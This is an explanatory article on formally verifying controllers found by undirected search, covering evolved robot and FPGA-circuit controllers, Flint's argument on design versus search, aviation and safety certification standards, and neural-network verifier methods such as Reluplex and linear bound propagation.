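# Verifying controllers produced by undirected search

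## Searched controllers, designed controllers and what verification asks of them

A controller is the part of a system that reads measurements and chooses actions, such as a thermostat, a car's cruise control or an aircraft's flight computer. Engineers have long built controllers part by part, with a reason for each part. They can also set up a search, in which a computer tries many complete controllers, scores each on how well it behaves and keeps the best. Nobody decides how the winning controller works internally. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a model of a system meets its requirements in every case the model allows, including cases nobody tested. Researchers disagree about whether controllers found by search are harder to verify than those designed by people, and about what to do if they are.

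### A number that must stay in bounds

In control engineering, the plant is the system that a controller acts on, whether a physical machine or a simulation. The controller reads the plant's state and sends back an action, which changes what the controller reads next. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a textbook on feedback, uses the term "closed loop" for two systems that influence each other in a cycle like this.

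One of the simplest possible plants has a single number $x$ as its state. At each time step, the controller chooses a number $u$, and the next state is $x' = x + u$. The specification, the exact statement of what the controller must or must never do, is that $x$ stays between −1 and 1 forever if it starts there.

A person might choose $u = -0.5x$, which pushes back with half the current value. Substituting gives $x' = 0.5x$. Half of any number between −1 and 1 is also between −1 and 1, and the same argument applies at every later step. This proves that $x$ stays in that range for unlimited time from any of the infinitely many starting values in it.

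Specifications are usually more detailed. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural networks in feedback, defines its problem by eleven items, among them the initial states, the law of motion, the disturbances that may affect the state, the number of time steps, a goal set and the unsafe states at each step. Small changes to these can determine whether a controller meets the specification. If a disturbance $w$ acts on the toy plant, so that $x' = x + u + w$, the rule $u = -0.5x$ still works when $w$ has size at most 0.5, but fails when $w$ can reach 0.6.

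The property must also cover the closed loop, not just the controller's output. Proving that $u$ never exceeds 0.5 in size is not enough, because a controller that always outputs 0.5 passes that check and moves $x$ from 0.8 to 1.3 in one step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, points out more generally that tools which check a network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe over time.

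### What is undirected about the search

An undirected search scores whole candidates on their behaviour and does not specify their internal structure. On the toy plant, it might run each candidate from a few hundred starting values and award a point for every step that $x$ stays in bounds. The rules $u = -0.5x$ and $u = -x$ both get perfect scores, as does any complicated formula that keeps $x$ in bounds on those runs. The score does not favour formulas with short proofs.

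Selection does act strongly on behaviour. Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003), in *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, evolved neural networks to drive a small simulated robot around obstacles. The score rewarded speed, and a trial ended when the robot hit something. In half of the runs with one type of controller, the robot learned to avoid obstacles by jerking forward and backward on the spot at full speed. The simulator had no inertia, so the robot could reverse without losing speed. This behaviour evolved easily in controllers with more human-designed structure, whose outputs were four named actions (forward, backward, left, right). It evolved in networks that set the motor speeds directly only when they had more than 20 hidden neurons and a wider range of weights.

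The essay *Search versus design* describes design as a loop of construction and factorization. In construction, a person puts pieces together until something works. In factorization, the person regroups the pieces into parts that each have a simple and accurate description. Search, on this account, consists only of construction. A designed controller is one whose parts a person chose for stated reasons, and a searched controller is one whose internals came out of an undirected search.

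Many controllers are partly designed and partly searched. For a harder task, Godzik and colleagues evolved a supervisor network that picked, at each moment, one of four behaviours from earlier runs: avoid obstacles, follow light, sweep the area, stop. People had chosen this division into parts, but the best supervisor almost never used "follow light". It turned towards the light with "stop", which in practice spun the robot on the spot, and then drove there with "avoid obstacles". Named parts are less useful when, as here, the names don't accurately describe what the parts do.

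### How much a person fixes beforehand

At the least constrained end of the range, the search also chooses the wiring. NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, breeds a population of neural networks and mutates both their weights (connection strengths) and their topology (which neurons exist and how they connect). According to *NeuroPAL* (2025), which applies NEAT to the game StarCraft, historical markings in the genetic encoding let networks of different shapes compete fairly. *Reinforcement learning of a biflagellate model microswimmer* (2025) uses NEAT to find a swimming stroke, with 100 candidate networks in each generation. In that study, a person fixed the inputs, the reward and the outputs, which are three arm forces.

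In a more constrained form of search, a person fixes the network's layout and evolution sets only the weights. Godzik's obstacle avoiders are an example. They had about 220 weights and evolved over 250 generations, with 30 parents and 150 offspring per generation. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) credits Tim Salimans and colleagues with showing in 2017 that this kind of search can match reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks. Reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves through trial and reward, usually uses a fixed layout too, and relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the direction in which a small change to all the weights at once improves the score fastest and takes a step that way.

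In the most constrained case, a person writes the whole control law and leaves only a few numbers for the search to set. The PID controller, one of the most common in engineering, sums terms proportional to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, so the search has three gains to set. For the toy plant, the corresponding law is $u = -kx$, which gives the closed loop $x' = (1-k)x$. The specification holds exactly when $k$ lies between 0 and 2. However the search picks $k$, verifying the result only requires comparing $k$ with these two limits.

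Program search by language models is hard to place on this scale. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write and rewrite Python functions that land a simulated spacecraft, and scored each function by its average reward over ten episodes. A person fixed little beyond the inputs, the four possible actions and the programming language. But the model had learned from human code, and the most successful variant of the search also gave it failure statistics and hints about the task. The resulting 59-line program looks like something a person would write, with separate rules for high, middle and low altitude. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) reports comparable work on two control tasks.

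Guo and colleagues say that such programs can be formally verified, though they report no proof. A reader can follow every line of their best program, but it landed successfully in 70% of episodes, so no one could prove that it always lands.

### Why evolution and gradient descent belong together

Evolution and gradient descent look like opposites, blind trial against calculus. They share the feature that matters for verification, since in their plain forms neither has a term in its score for how the controller is organised inside. There is a mathematical link as well. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a single network whose weights all receive small random changes of variance $\sigma^2$. If a change raises the loss (the error to be minimised) by $\Delta U$, the procedure accepts it with probability $\min(1, e^{-\beta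 \Delta U})$, where $\beta$ sets how strict the test is. In the limit of small changes the weights follow

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i} + \text{noise},$$

where $x_i$ now stands for the $i$-th weight. This is gradient descent with learning rate $\beta\sigma^2/2$ plus random jitter, and averaging over many runs removes the jitter. The result holds for any layout of the network. It does not extend to interacting populations or to mutations of topology, as the paper itself says, and so it leaves out NEAT.

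Evolution strategies and gradient-based reinforcement learning can reach similar performance with very different weights. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a language model on four tasks with each method. Evolution strategies perturb all the weights at random many times, then move towards the perturbations that scored well. Accuracy was similar, but the total change to the weights was 87 to 107 times larger under evolution. The change was also far more spread out, with under 4% of the weights practically unchanged, against about 88% under the gradient method. They attribute this to evolution drifting at random along all the directions that barely affect the task. The experiments used language models with billions of weights, and nobody measured how hard they were to verify, so the same might or might not hold for controllers. Still, the result is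 a reason not to assume that controllers from two searches are equally hard to verify because they score equally well.

### Proof, testing and explanation

People often say "verify" when they mean testing or explanation. Testing runs the controller on chosen cases or searches for a case that breaks the specification. Engineers call that search falsification. Explanation helps a person understand how the controller works. In *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on checking autonomous systems, Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues treat falsification, reachability analysis (computing every state the control loop can enter) and explainability as separate topics.

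A contrived controller for the toy plant shows how far testing and proof can come apart. It uses the function ReLU$(z) = \max(0, z)$, a standard building block of neural networks:

$$u = -0.5x + 2000\,[\text{ReLU}(x - 0.8045) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.805) + \text{ReLU}(x - 0.8055)]$$

The bracket is zero except in an interval 0.001 wide around 0.805, where it produces a spike. From $x = 0.805$, the next state is about 1.40. Testing every start from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01 reveals no failures because none of the 201 runs enters that interval. Roughly one random start in 5,000 fails, and a proof attempt must encounter these failures.

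Understanding how a controller works is neither necessary nor sufficient for proving its properties. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a program that proves inequalities about a network by computing guaranteed bounds on its output, and nobody needs to know what any neuron is for. Matteini (2018), in *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks*, is therefore too quick to conclude that the properties of evolved networks, except very small ones, are impossible to test because nobody knows how the networks work inside. Conversely, an engineer can understand the purpose of every part of a controller and still miss an input that makes it fail.

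A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Many practical tools are sound but give up completeness for speed, and the program that Li and colleagues describe can return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Even the designed rule $u = -0.5x$ can produce an "unknown". A crude verifier that uses only the ranges of $x$ (−1 to 1) and $u$ (−0.5 to 0.5) calculates that $x + u$ lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and cannot confirm the specification. This bound is too loose because it ignores the fact that $u$ always opposes $x$. Treating positive and negative $x$ separately fixes the bound but takes two calculations instead of one.

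A certificate is a mathematical object whose checkable conditions imply the property. The classic kind is a Lyapunov function $V(x)$, a sort of energy that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. For the toy plant, $V(x) = x^2$ works, since $u = -0.5x$ turns $x^2$ into $0.25x^2$. Because $V$ can only fall, $|x|$ never exceeds its starting value, so the specification holds.

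### Harder at what, and harder than what

The phrase "harder to verify" covers four separate questions. One is whether a proof is harder to find. Finding one requires a person or program to come up with $V(x) = x^2$ or the right way to split the cases. Another is whether a proof is harder to check once it exists. The proof for the linear rule can be checked at a glance, but for a large network, even a correct certificate must be shown to satisfy an inequality at every state, which can be most of the work.

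Verification also requires a stated property. "Keep $x$ in bounds" can be stated without any knowledge of the controller, so a searched controller is at no disadvantage here. However, people using search are tempted to treat the score as a specification, and an average reward over ten episodes doesn't specify anything that must always hold. Finally, the model used in the proof must match the machine. A proof that Godzik's jerking robot never hits an obstacle could be correct for a simulator without inertia and worth little for a robot that has mass. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit raises the same concern about the controller itself, because it depended on physical effects outside the usual logic model of its chip.

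Guo and colleagues contrast their 59 lines of code with a neural network of about 10,000 parameters and call the code easier to certify. That may be true, but search produced both, so any advantage comes from the controller's form and size, not from design. A fair test would compare controllers that have the same task, specification, performance and size, and differ only in whether they were searched for or designed. For some tasks, no such test is possible. *Search versus design* gives the example of telling cats from dogs in pictures, which search can solve but nobody knows how to design a program for.

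There are four competing views on verifying controllers produced by search. The first, stated most clearly in *Search versus design*, is that search removes what a proof needs, namely parts with accurate descriptions that a person can check one at a time. The second, implicit in the work of Li and colleagues, is that a controller's origin is irrelevant because a verifier needs only a function and a property. The third, represented by Abate (2025) in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, is that the search should also produce the proof, by training a certificate alongside the controller and having a solver check it. The fourth is that proof should be replaced with heavy testing and run-time guards, which are simpler, trusted components that override the controller when it is about to break a safety condition. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey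 of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, and Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* argue for testing on the grounds that formal methods often cannot handle systems as complex as those people deploy.

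## The view that search removes what a proof needs

A designed controller usually comes with an account of how it works, such as drawings, code comments, and a manual for each component. Alex Flint argues in *Search versus design* that people trust complicated machines because of such accounts, and that search doesn't produce them. Flint writes more about trust than about formal proof, so applying the argument to verification requires an extra step.

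### Parts with simple and accurate descriptions

Factorization, the step of design that search leaves out, is routine for programmers. When a function gets too long to keep in mind, they separate out part of it, such as the lines that find the minimum of a mathematical function, and give that part a short description, like "takes a function and a starting point and returns the minimum." From then on, they need to remember only the description.

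Flint calls such a description a "helpful story". It must be simple enough for a person to grasp easily, and accurate enough that someone who treats the part as if it were that simple won't be harmed or surprised. A comprehensible artifact has a description like this, as do its parts and their parts, and only a limited amount of "glue" joins the parts at each level. A person checking a car or a large program therefore never has to understand more than a fixed amount at once, however big the whole is.

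Flint thinks search won't produce such descriptions by luck because well-organised systems are so rare. Nearly all valid Python programs are tangled, and a person reading them at random would take a very long time to find one that could pass a code review. Flint presumes that well-organised neural networks are just as rare, and that even if training started from one, each step would probably lead away from it. Flint mentions a partial exception, which is that trees and human bodies do contain subsystems, perhaps because a genome can hold only so much information. Researchers have since measured how much structure trained networks contain.

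Flint's main example is sorting. Suppose lives depend on a program that sorts whole numbers, and a trained network has passed every test. The tests only covered lists up to some length and numbers up to some size, so passing them can't guarantee that the network handles longer lists or larger numbers correctly. Flint would take the network apart, describe in rough code what each piece seemed to do, and only then try to decide whether the whole was a correct sorting method, perhaps with formal verification.

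### From descriptions to contracts

For a proof, the counterpart of a helpful story is a contract. A contract on a part $M$ states that if the inputs satisfy a condition $A$, the outputs satisfy a condition $G$, which logicians write $\{A\}\,M\,\{G\}$. Contracts chain together:

$$\text{if } \{A\}\,M_1\,\{B\} \text{ and } \{B\}\,M_2\,\{C\}, \text{ then } \{A\}\,M_1;M_2\,\{C\},$$

where $M_1;M_2$ means that the output of $M_1$ feeds $M_2$.

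Take the toy plant $x' = x + u$, whose state must stay between −1 and 1, and suppose that the controller can't read $x$ directly. A filter cleans up a noisy sensor and passes on an estimate $e$. Its contract is that $e$ is always within 0.1 of $x$. With the control law $u = -0.5e$, the next state is

$$x' = x - 0.5e = 0.5x - 0.5(e - x),$$

so its size is at most 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and the specification holds. The proof uses the filter's contract and nothing else about the filter. The filter could have ten thousand lines of code, and a different engineer could prove its contract or replace it with another filter that has the same contract.

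The savings grow quickly with size. If engineers can check ten parts one at a time, and each part has 100 internal states, they have 1,000 states to check. Checking the parts together could involve up to $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, combinations.

An engineer can cut a searched controller into pieces, for example between two layers of a network, but a true statement about the signals crossing the cut may be as long as the half of the network that produces them. Flint points out that a network that tells cats from dogs is easy to describe from the outside, since it takes in a picture and puts out a label, but it lacks such descriptions on the inside. Similarly, a searched controller can have a specification for the whole without any contracts on its parts from which to prove that specification.

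Approximate descriptions don't supply what a proof needs. Flint discusses an experiment by Mike Wu and colleagues, who trained medical networks so that small decision trees would mimic them. The trees gave the same prediction as the network in about 85 to 90% of test cases. Flint objects that the trees describe the network's outputs, not its workings, and don't help in the cases where tree and network disagree. The objection is even stronger for proofs, because a proof can't rely on a contract that fails on a single permitted input.

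Designers also get descriptions wrong, so the contracts they supply are only candidates and still have to be proved. While writing a small program, Flint assumed that a "forbidden" error from an online service meant a login problem, as it usually does, but the service returned that error when a project did not exist yet.

Search can produce readable parts if people restrict what it searches through. Cynthia Rudin, whose work Flint reviews, searches for the best short list of if-then rules. She argues that for any finite dataset, many models are almost equally good, and that at least one of them is likely to be readable. Flint welcomes this but also wants methods that build a complex system and its manual together, and concedes that nobody knows how to automate that.

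### A circuit that ignored the contracts on its own parts

The most vivid evidence for this view comes from hardware. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic and wiring a computer can change by writing to the chip's memory. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment, first presented in 1996, in which an evolutionary algorithm wrote to that memory directly. The experiment used a 10 × 10 corner of the 64 × 64 cells on a Xilinx XC6216. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR, and exchanged signals only with its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits determined the whole circuit.

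The task was to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding the output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by counting ticks between one edge of the wave and the next, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. A hundred cells therefore had to measure intervals vastly longer than their own reaction times, which many people thought couldn't be done.

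To score a candidate, a computer loaded it onto the real chip and played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. If $i_t$ is its reading for tone $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones, then

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|.$$

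Thompson chose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a plain wire from input to output would score zero. The formula rewards only the gap between the average voltages for the two tones.

The population had 50 circuits and started from random bits. Each generation kept the best circuit and bred 49 new ones, with an average of 2.7 flipped bits per circuit. At first the best circuit put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220 the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very odd waveforms in between. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run continued to generation 5,000 and took two to three weeks.

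Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed by freezing cells at constant values and keeping every freeze that did no harm. Only 32 cells remained unfrozen. Some of these had no wired path from their output to the circuit's output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse. In one case the damage was severe, although the frozen function's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

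The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the laboratory had experienced during the run. The output flickered on the 10 kHz tone when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, and on the 1 kHz tone when he opened the windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5 °C. Moving the best circuit to another corner of the same chip reduced its fitness by about 7%, though another member of the population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored full performance. The circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

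This chip came with contracts that each cell computes its logical function and that unconnected cells don't affect each other. Those contracts hold only if engineers follow certain rules, chiefly that signals may travel around a loop only at set moments, so that every gate has time to settle before its inputs change. The score didn't depend on following these rules, and the winning circuit broke them. Thompson describes ordinary design much as Flint did more than twenty years earlier. Engineers divide a system into parts they can understand individually, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. Here, the search started with parts that already had contracts but used them in ways the contracts didn't cover.

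### What the analysis recovered

Thompson later analyzed the circuit with Paul Layzell. They drew it as a logic diagram, as if every cell behaved as specified, and the diagram was partly right. A high input forces certain gates to a fixed output whatever their other inputs are. This breaks the feedback loops in two of the circuit's three sections, and within 20 nanoseconds every gate there has a constant value. The third section holds the output steady.

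The researchers could not explain the timing. The circuit identifies the tone within 200 nanoseconds of the end of each high pulse, based on how long the pulse lasted. Yet it seemed to be idle during the pulse. Its power consumption fell to the resting level, and a detector they built for stray signals found none. Neither a simulation of the logic diagram nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. Their best guess was that some unintended capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

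They also went back to the first circuit in the run that responded to frequency at all. Its immediate ancestor didn't respond, although the two had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored. Any verifier working from the diagrams would have to give both circuits the same verdict, and it would be wrong about one of them. This is the best evidence for the view, because it shows a case where even a skilled verifier could not have produced a correct proof using the standard model.

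The analysis also contains the first reply to the view. Thompson and Layzell wanted to know whether the circuit might run well for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, which short fitness tests could never reveal. Without knowing how the circuit measures time, they concluded that this was highly unlikely, because each high pulse drives the gates to the same fixed values. This is not a proof, however, because it covers only the gates. Something else in the chip must carry information about the length of the pulse while the gates are static, and that hidden quantity could drift as the chip ages.

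### Searching under harder conditions

As a remedy, Thompson's 1997 paper proposes changing the search to score every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that work on all of them do well. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, report that he later built such a test environment and named it the Evolvatron. Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, and Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, pursued the same aim. A circuit that relies on the quirks of one chip scores badly under this scheme, so the survivors should behave more as expected from their logic diagrams. However, success on all ten chips doesn't prove that a circuit will work on another chip.

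Whitley and colleagues also ran a small test that weakens the link between search and dependence on the chip. They built an oscillator by hand, using a loop of cells with no clock, and loaded it onto four modern FPGAs of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of almost 6%. Although people had designed the circuit, its frequency varied between chips because it depended only on the physical delays in the cells.

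Search can also stay within the rules. Tetteh, Dias and Ryan (2022), in *Grammatical Evolution of Complex Digital Circuits in SystemVerilog*, evolved circuits as text in a language that hardware engineers use, and standard software then translated the text into gates. They regard circuits evolved gate by gate as harder to interpret and slower to verify, for the same reasons that engineers give for not designing large circuits that way. On this account, the level of description matters more than who or what wrote it. One of the circuits was an adder for two 64-bit numbers, which they tested on extreme and random cases because nobody could run all $2^{128}$ pairs of inputs. The result shows that search can produce readable circuits, but the tests don't prove that the adder is correct.

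### Meeting a specification without anyone knowing how

In *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem*, Sekanina (2005) concluded from a series of experiments with evolved circuits that evolution can produce a system that meets its specification, but that people generally don't understand how or why the system computes anything and so can't classify it as a computing mechanism. The "implementation problem" is the philosophical question of when a physical object carries out an abstract computation.

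Engineers ordinarily start from an abstract model and work down to the chip, so they know at every stage which voltage stands for which symbol. Evolution instead changes the physical device until its outputs are right. People know what the input and output voltages stand for, because they chose the meanings, but they don't know what the voltages in between stand for. They therefore can't state a contract for an internal part, let alone prove that the part meets it.

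Sekanina nevertheless accepts that evolved systems can meet their specifications, and anyone can confirm this for small circuits. The thesis includes evolved circuits with seven inputs and no memory. Such a circuit has $2^7 = 128$ possible input combinations. If each gate computes its intended logic function, testing all of them is a complete proof, even if nobody knows how the circuit works.

### What certifiers take for granted

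Regulators rely on much the same assumption as Flint, who notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft partly on tests and partly on the manufacturer's description of each subsystem. For the software on board, manufacturers generally follow DO-178C, a standard from the aviation body RTCA. It requires traceability, meaning that every requirement can be traced to the code that implements it, and every piece of code to a requirement. It also requires structural coverage, for which engineers write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there.

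For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The conditions in "if (A and B) or C" have eight combinations of true and false, but four well-chosen tests are enough. Such testing is far from a proof, but it works reasonably well because programmers tend to write a separate branch for each thing the requirements mention.

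Network weights have no such correspondence. A single weight can affect the output for a huge range of inputs, so no one can say which requirement it implements. Structural coverage is easy to achieve but gives engineers very little information. The toy controller with a narrow spike at $x = 0.805$ contains three ReLU functions, each with two branches, depending on whether its input is above zero. Two tests, from $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, achieve full coverage by exercising both branches of all three functions. The next states are 0 and 0.5, so both tests pass. The controller still fails from 0.805, because the spike appears only where the first ReLU is on and the third is off, and neither test produces that combination. With $n$ ReLUs there are up to $2^n$ combinations, but coverage measures each ReLU separately.

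A person could write that controller by hand, so the failure comes from the controller's form, not from search. The 59-line landing program that Guo and colleagues found by search has ordinary branches, and engineers could measure its coverage and try to trace its rules to requirements. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, also lets manufacturers offer formal proofs in place of some tests. Controllers made of weights fit certification practice poorly, but that practice doesn't rule out a controller just because search produced it.

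Still, the difficulty has kept controllers found by search out of some critical jobs. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware* that Adrian Stoica and colleagues judged that nobody could realistically evolve a spacecraft's critical control systems in flight, because no one had a way to validate the results. Stoica's group worked on sensors instead.

Standards bodies have begun to write separate rules for learned components. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) found only a few standards that deal with machine learning in safety-critical systems. It names ISO/PAS 8800 for cars, ISO/IEC 24029 and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469, all of which recommend formal methods where the risk is high. IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, did not consider neural networks. In aviation, SAE International and its European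 counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint group to write ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for developing aircraft products that use machine learning. In its published guidance on what it calls learning assurance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence about the data, the training process and how well the result generalises.

In the workflow that Fink and colleagues take from the newer standards, a safety engineer derives a requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into a concrete limit, such as a maximum temperature, and a formal methods specialist writes that limit as a property that a tool can check. Traceability from the requirement ends at the network as a whole. The standards keep the contract on the network but no longer expect contracts on its internal parts.

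### The premise about size

Flint and Thompson make a strong case that undirected search can leave people without an understanding of a system. But the 128-case circuit shows that a proof doesn't always require that understanding. The argument extends to proof only if, for systems of the size people care about, every practical proof has to go through parts that somebody can describe.

Sorting, Flint's own example, is a good test of this. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares the numbers at two positions in a list and puts the smaller one first. Suppose search has wired the comparators together in a way that nobody can follow. If the network fails on some list, it outputs a number $a$ ahead of a smaller number $b$. Now replace every number in that list by 1 if it is at least $a$ and by 0 otherwise. What a comparator does depends only on which number is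 larger, so the ones and zeros end up where the original numbers did, and the output has a 1 ahead of a 0. Any network that fails on some list therefore also fails on a list of zeros and ones. For 16 positions there are 65,536 such lists, and if the network sorts them all, it sorts every possible list of 16 numbers.

This result, the zero-one principle, covers the infinitely many lists that Flint worried about, and it doesn't require knowing how the network works. It does rely on one contract, the comparator's, which a person supplied by choosing the components the search could use. Flint's sorting network was a neural network with no comparators, so the principle would not apply to it.

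The shortcut also takes far more computation as lists get longer. There are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ lists of zeros and ones with 64 positions. Merge sort, a designed method that splits a list in two, sorts each half and merges the results, has a short proof for lists of any length. Merging two sorted halves gives a sorted list, and the same reasoning covers the sorting of each half. That proof relies on the halves and on the contract that each comes back sorted, and a tangle of comparators has neither. In this example, a proof takes more computation as the system grows because the system lacks parts, but it is never impossible in principle. Automated solvers can prove properties of a network that no one understands, so how serious the problem is for controllers depends on how large a system these solvers can handle before the computation becomes impractical.

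## The view that origin does not matter: how a verifier treats a network

A program that verifies neural networks takes two files as input, one containing the network's layout and weights and the other stating the property to check. Its algorithm does not depend on whether an engineer evolved the weights, trained them by gradient descent or typed them in by hand, so two networks with the same layout and weights get the same verdict on the same property.

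On this view, it matters little that searched systems lack the descriptions Flint wants, because a verifier has an exact formula for each neuron. A proof about the network is a calculation that combines all those formulas. This calculation can be enormous, and most research on verifiers is about making it smaller.

### One ReLU, two linear cases

The networks that people most often verify alternate between weighted sums and ReLUs. Weighted sums are linear, and linear problems are easy. Linear programming, a standard method from the 1940s, can find the largest value of a linear function subject to thousands of linear inequalities. A ReLU is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces. If $y = \text{ReLU}(z)$, then

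$$\text{either } z \ge 0 \text{ and } y = z, \quad \text{or } z \le 0 \text{ and } y = 0.$$

Once a verifier has picked one of these cases for every ReLU, only linear conditions remain. The verifier then adds the opposite of the property, for example that the output is too large, and checks whether any input satisfies all the conditions. If no choice of cases allows such an input, the property holds.

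The rule $u = -0.5x$ for the toy plant can be written as a very small network:

$$u = -0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

Suppose $x$ starts between −1 and 1, and the verifier looks for a next state $x' = x + u$ above 1. If the first ReLU is on and the second is off, then $x \ge 0$ and $x' = 0.5x$, which exceeds 1 only when $x$ exceeds 2, outside the allowed range. If the first is off and the second is on, $x'$ is at most 0. The other two combinations are possible only at $x = 0$, where $x'$ is also 0. So $x'$ never exceeds 1, and by symmetry it never falls below −1.

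The same procedure catches the contrived controller whose spike escaped all 201 tests. Its three ReLUs have eight on-off combinations, but only four are possible, because they switch on in order as $x$ rises. With all three off or all three on, the spike vanishes and $x' = 0.5x$. With only the first on,

$$x' = 0.5x + 2000(x - 0.8045),$$

which passes 1 when $x$ reaches about 0.8048. A verifier therefore finds the failure after examining four cases, however narrow the spike is.

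Engineers can also hand the choice of cases to a general-purpose optimiser. If $z$ lies between $a$ and $b$, with $a < 0 < b$, they add a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1 and require

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le b\,\delta, \quad y \le z - a(1-\delta).$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ forces $y = z$, and setting $\delta = 0$ forces $y = 0$. The result is a mixed-integer program, and companies have sold software for solving these for decades.

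A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, on-off combinations, so a verifier can't try them all.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was an early attempt to avoid most of the splitting. It first ignores the ReLUs and uses the simplex method, a procedure for linear programming, to find values that satisfy the linear conditions. Some ReLUs will have inconsistent values in this solution, such as $z = 0.3$ and $y = 0$. Reluplex changes one of the two values, restores the linear conditions and moves on to the next inconsistent ReLU. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only if it has to correct that ReLU repeatedly. Many ReLUs never need a split, because they don't affect the property or because the other conditions already determine whether they are on.

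### Calculating bounds

Calculating a range that must contain the output takes less computation. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, passes ranges through the network one operation at a time. For the toy network, this is the crude calculation that puts $x'$ between −1.5 and 1.5. It includes the case where $x = 1$ and $u = 0.5$, although those values never occur together.

Splitting on the sign of $x$ is enough to fix this. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is 0, so $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0, and $x'$ lies between −0.5 and 1. For negative $x$, $x'$ lies between −1 and 0.5. Both ranges only just stay within the limits.

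Linear bound propagation avoids even this split by keeping track of how each quantity depends on $x$. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For $z$ between −1 and 1, ReLU$(z)$ is never above $(z+1)/2$ and never below $\alpha z$, where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. Putting the lower line in for the first ReLU and the upper line for the second gives

$$x' \;\le\; x - 0.5\alpha x + 0.25(1 - x) \;=\; (0.75 - 0.5\alpha)\,x + 0.25.$$

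The right-hand side is largest at $x = 1$, where it equals $1 - 0.5\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives a bound of 1, which barely proves the property, while $\alpha = 1$ gives 0.5, the true maximum. The lower bound works the same way.

| Method | Range for $x'$ | Proves that $x'$ stays between −1 and 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | −1.5 to 1.5 | No |
| Intervals, split on the sign of $x$ | −0.5 to 1 and −1 to 0.5 | Yes |
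| Linear bounds, $\alpha = 0$ | −1 to 1 | Yes |
| Linear bounds, $\alpha = 1$ | −0.5 to 0.5 (exact) | Yes |

A verifier must choose thousands of such slopes for a large network. α,β-CROWN, the program that Li and colleagues describe, improves them by gradient ascent, the same kind of search that trains networks. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can only make the bound too loose to be useful.

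### Branch and bound

Bounds alone often fail on deep networks because the gaps between the lines add up from layer to layer. The leading tools therefore combine bounds with splitting, a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier first calculates bounds for the whole set of allowed inputs. If they prove the property, it stops. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, calculates tighter bounds for each half, and keeps splitting only the pieces that remain undecided. A single good bound can settle a huge number of on-off combinations at once.

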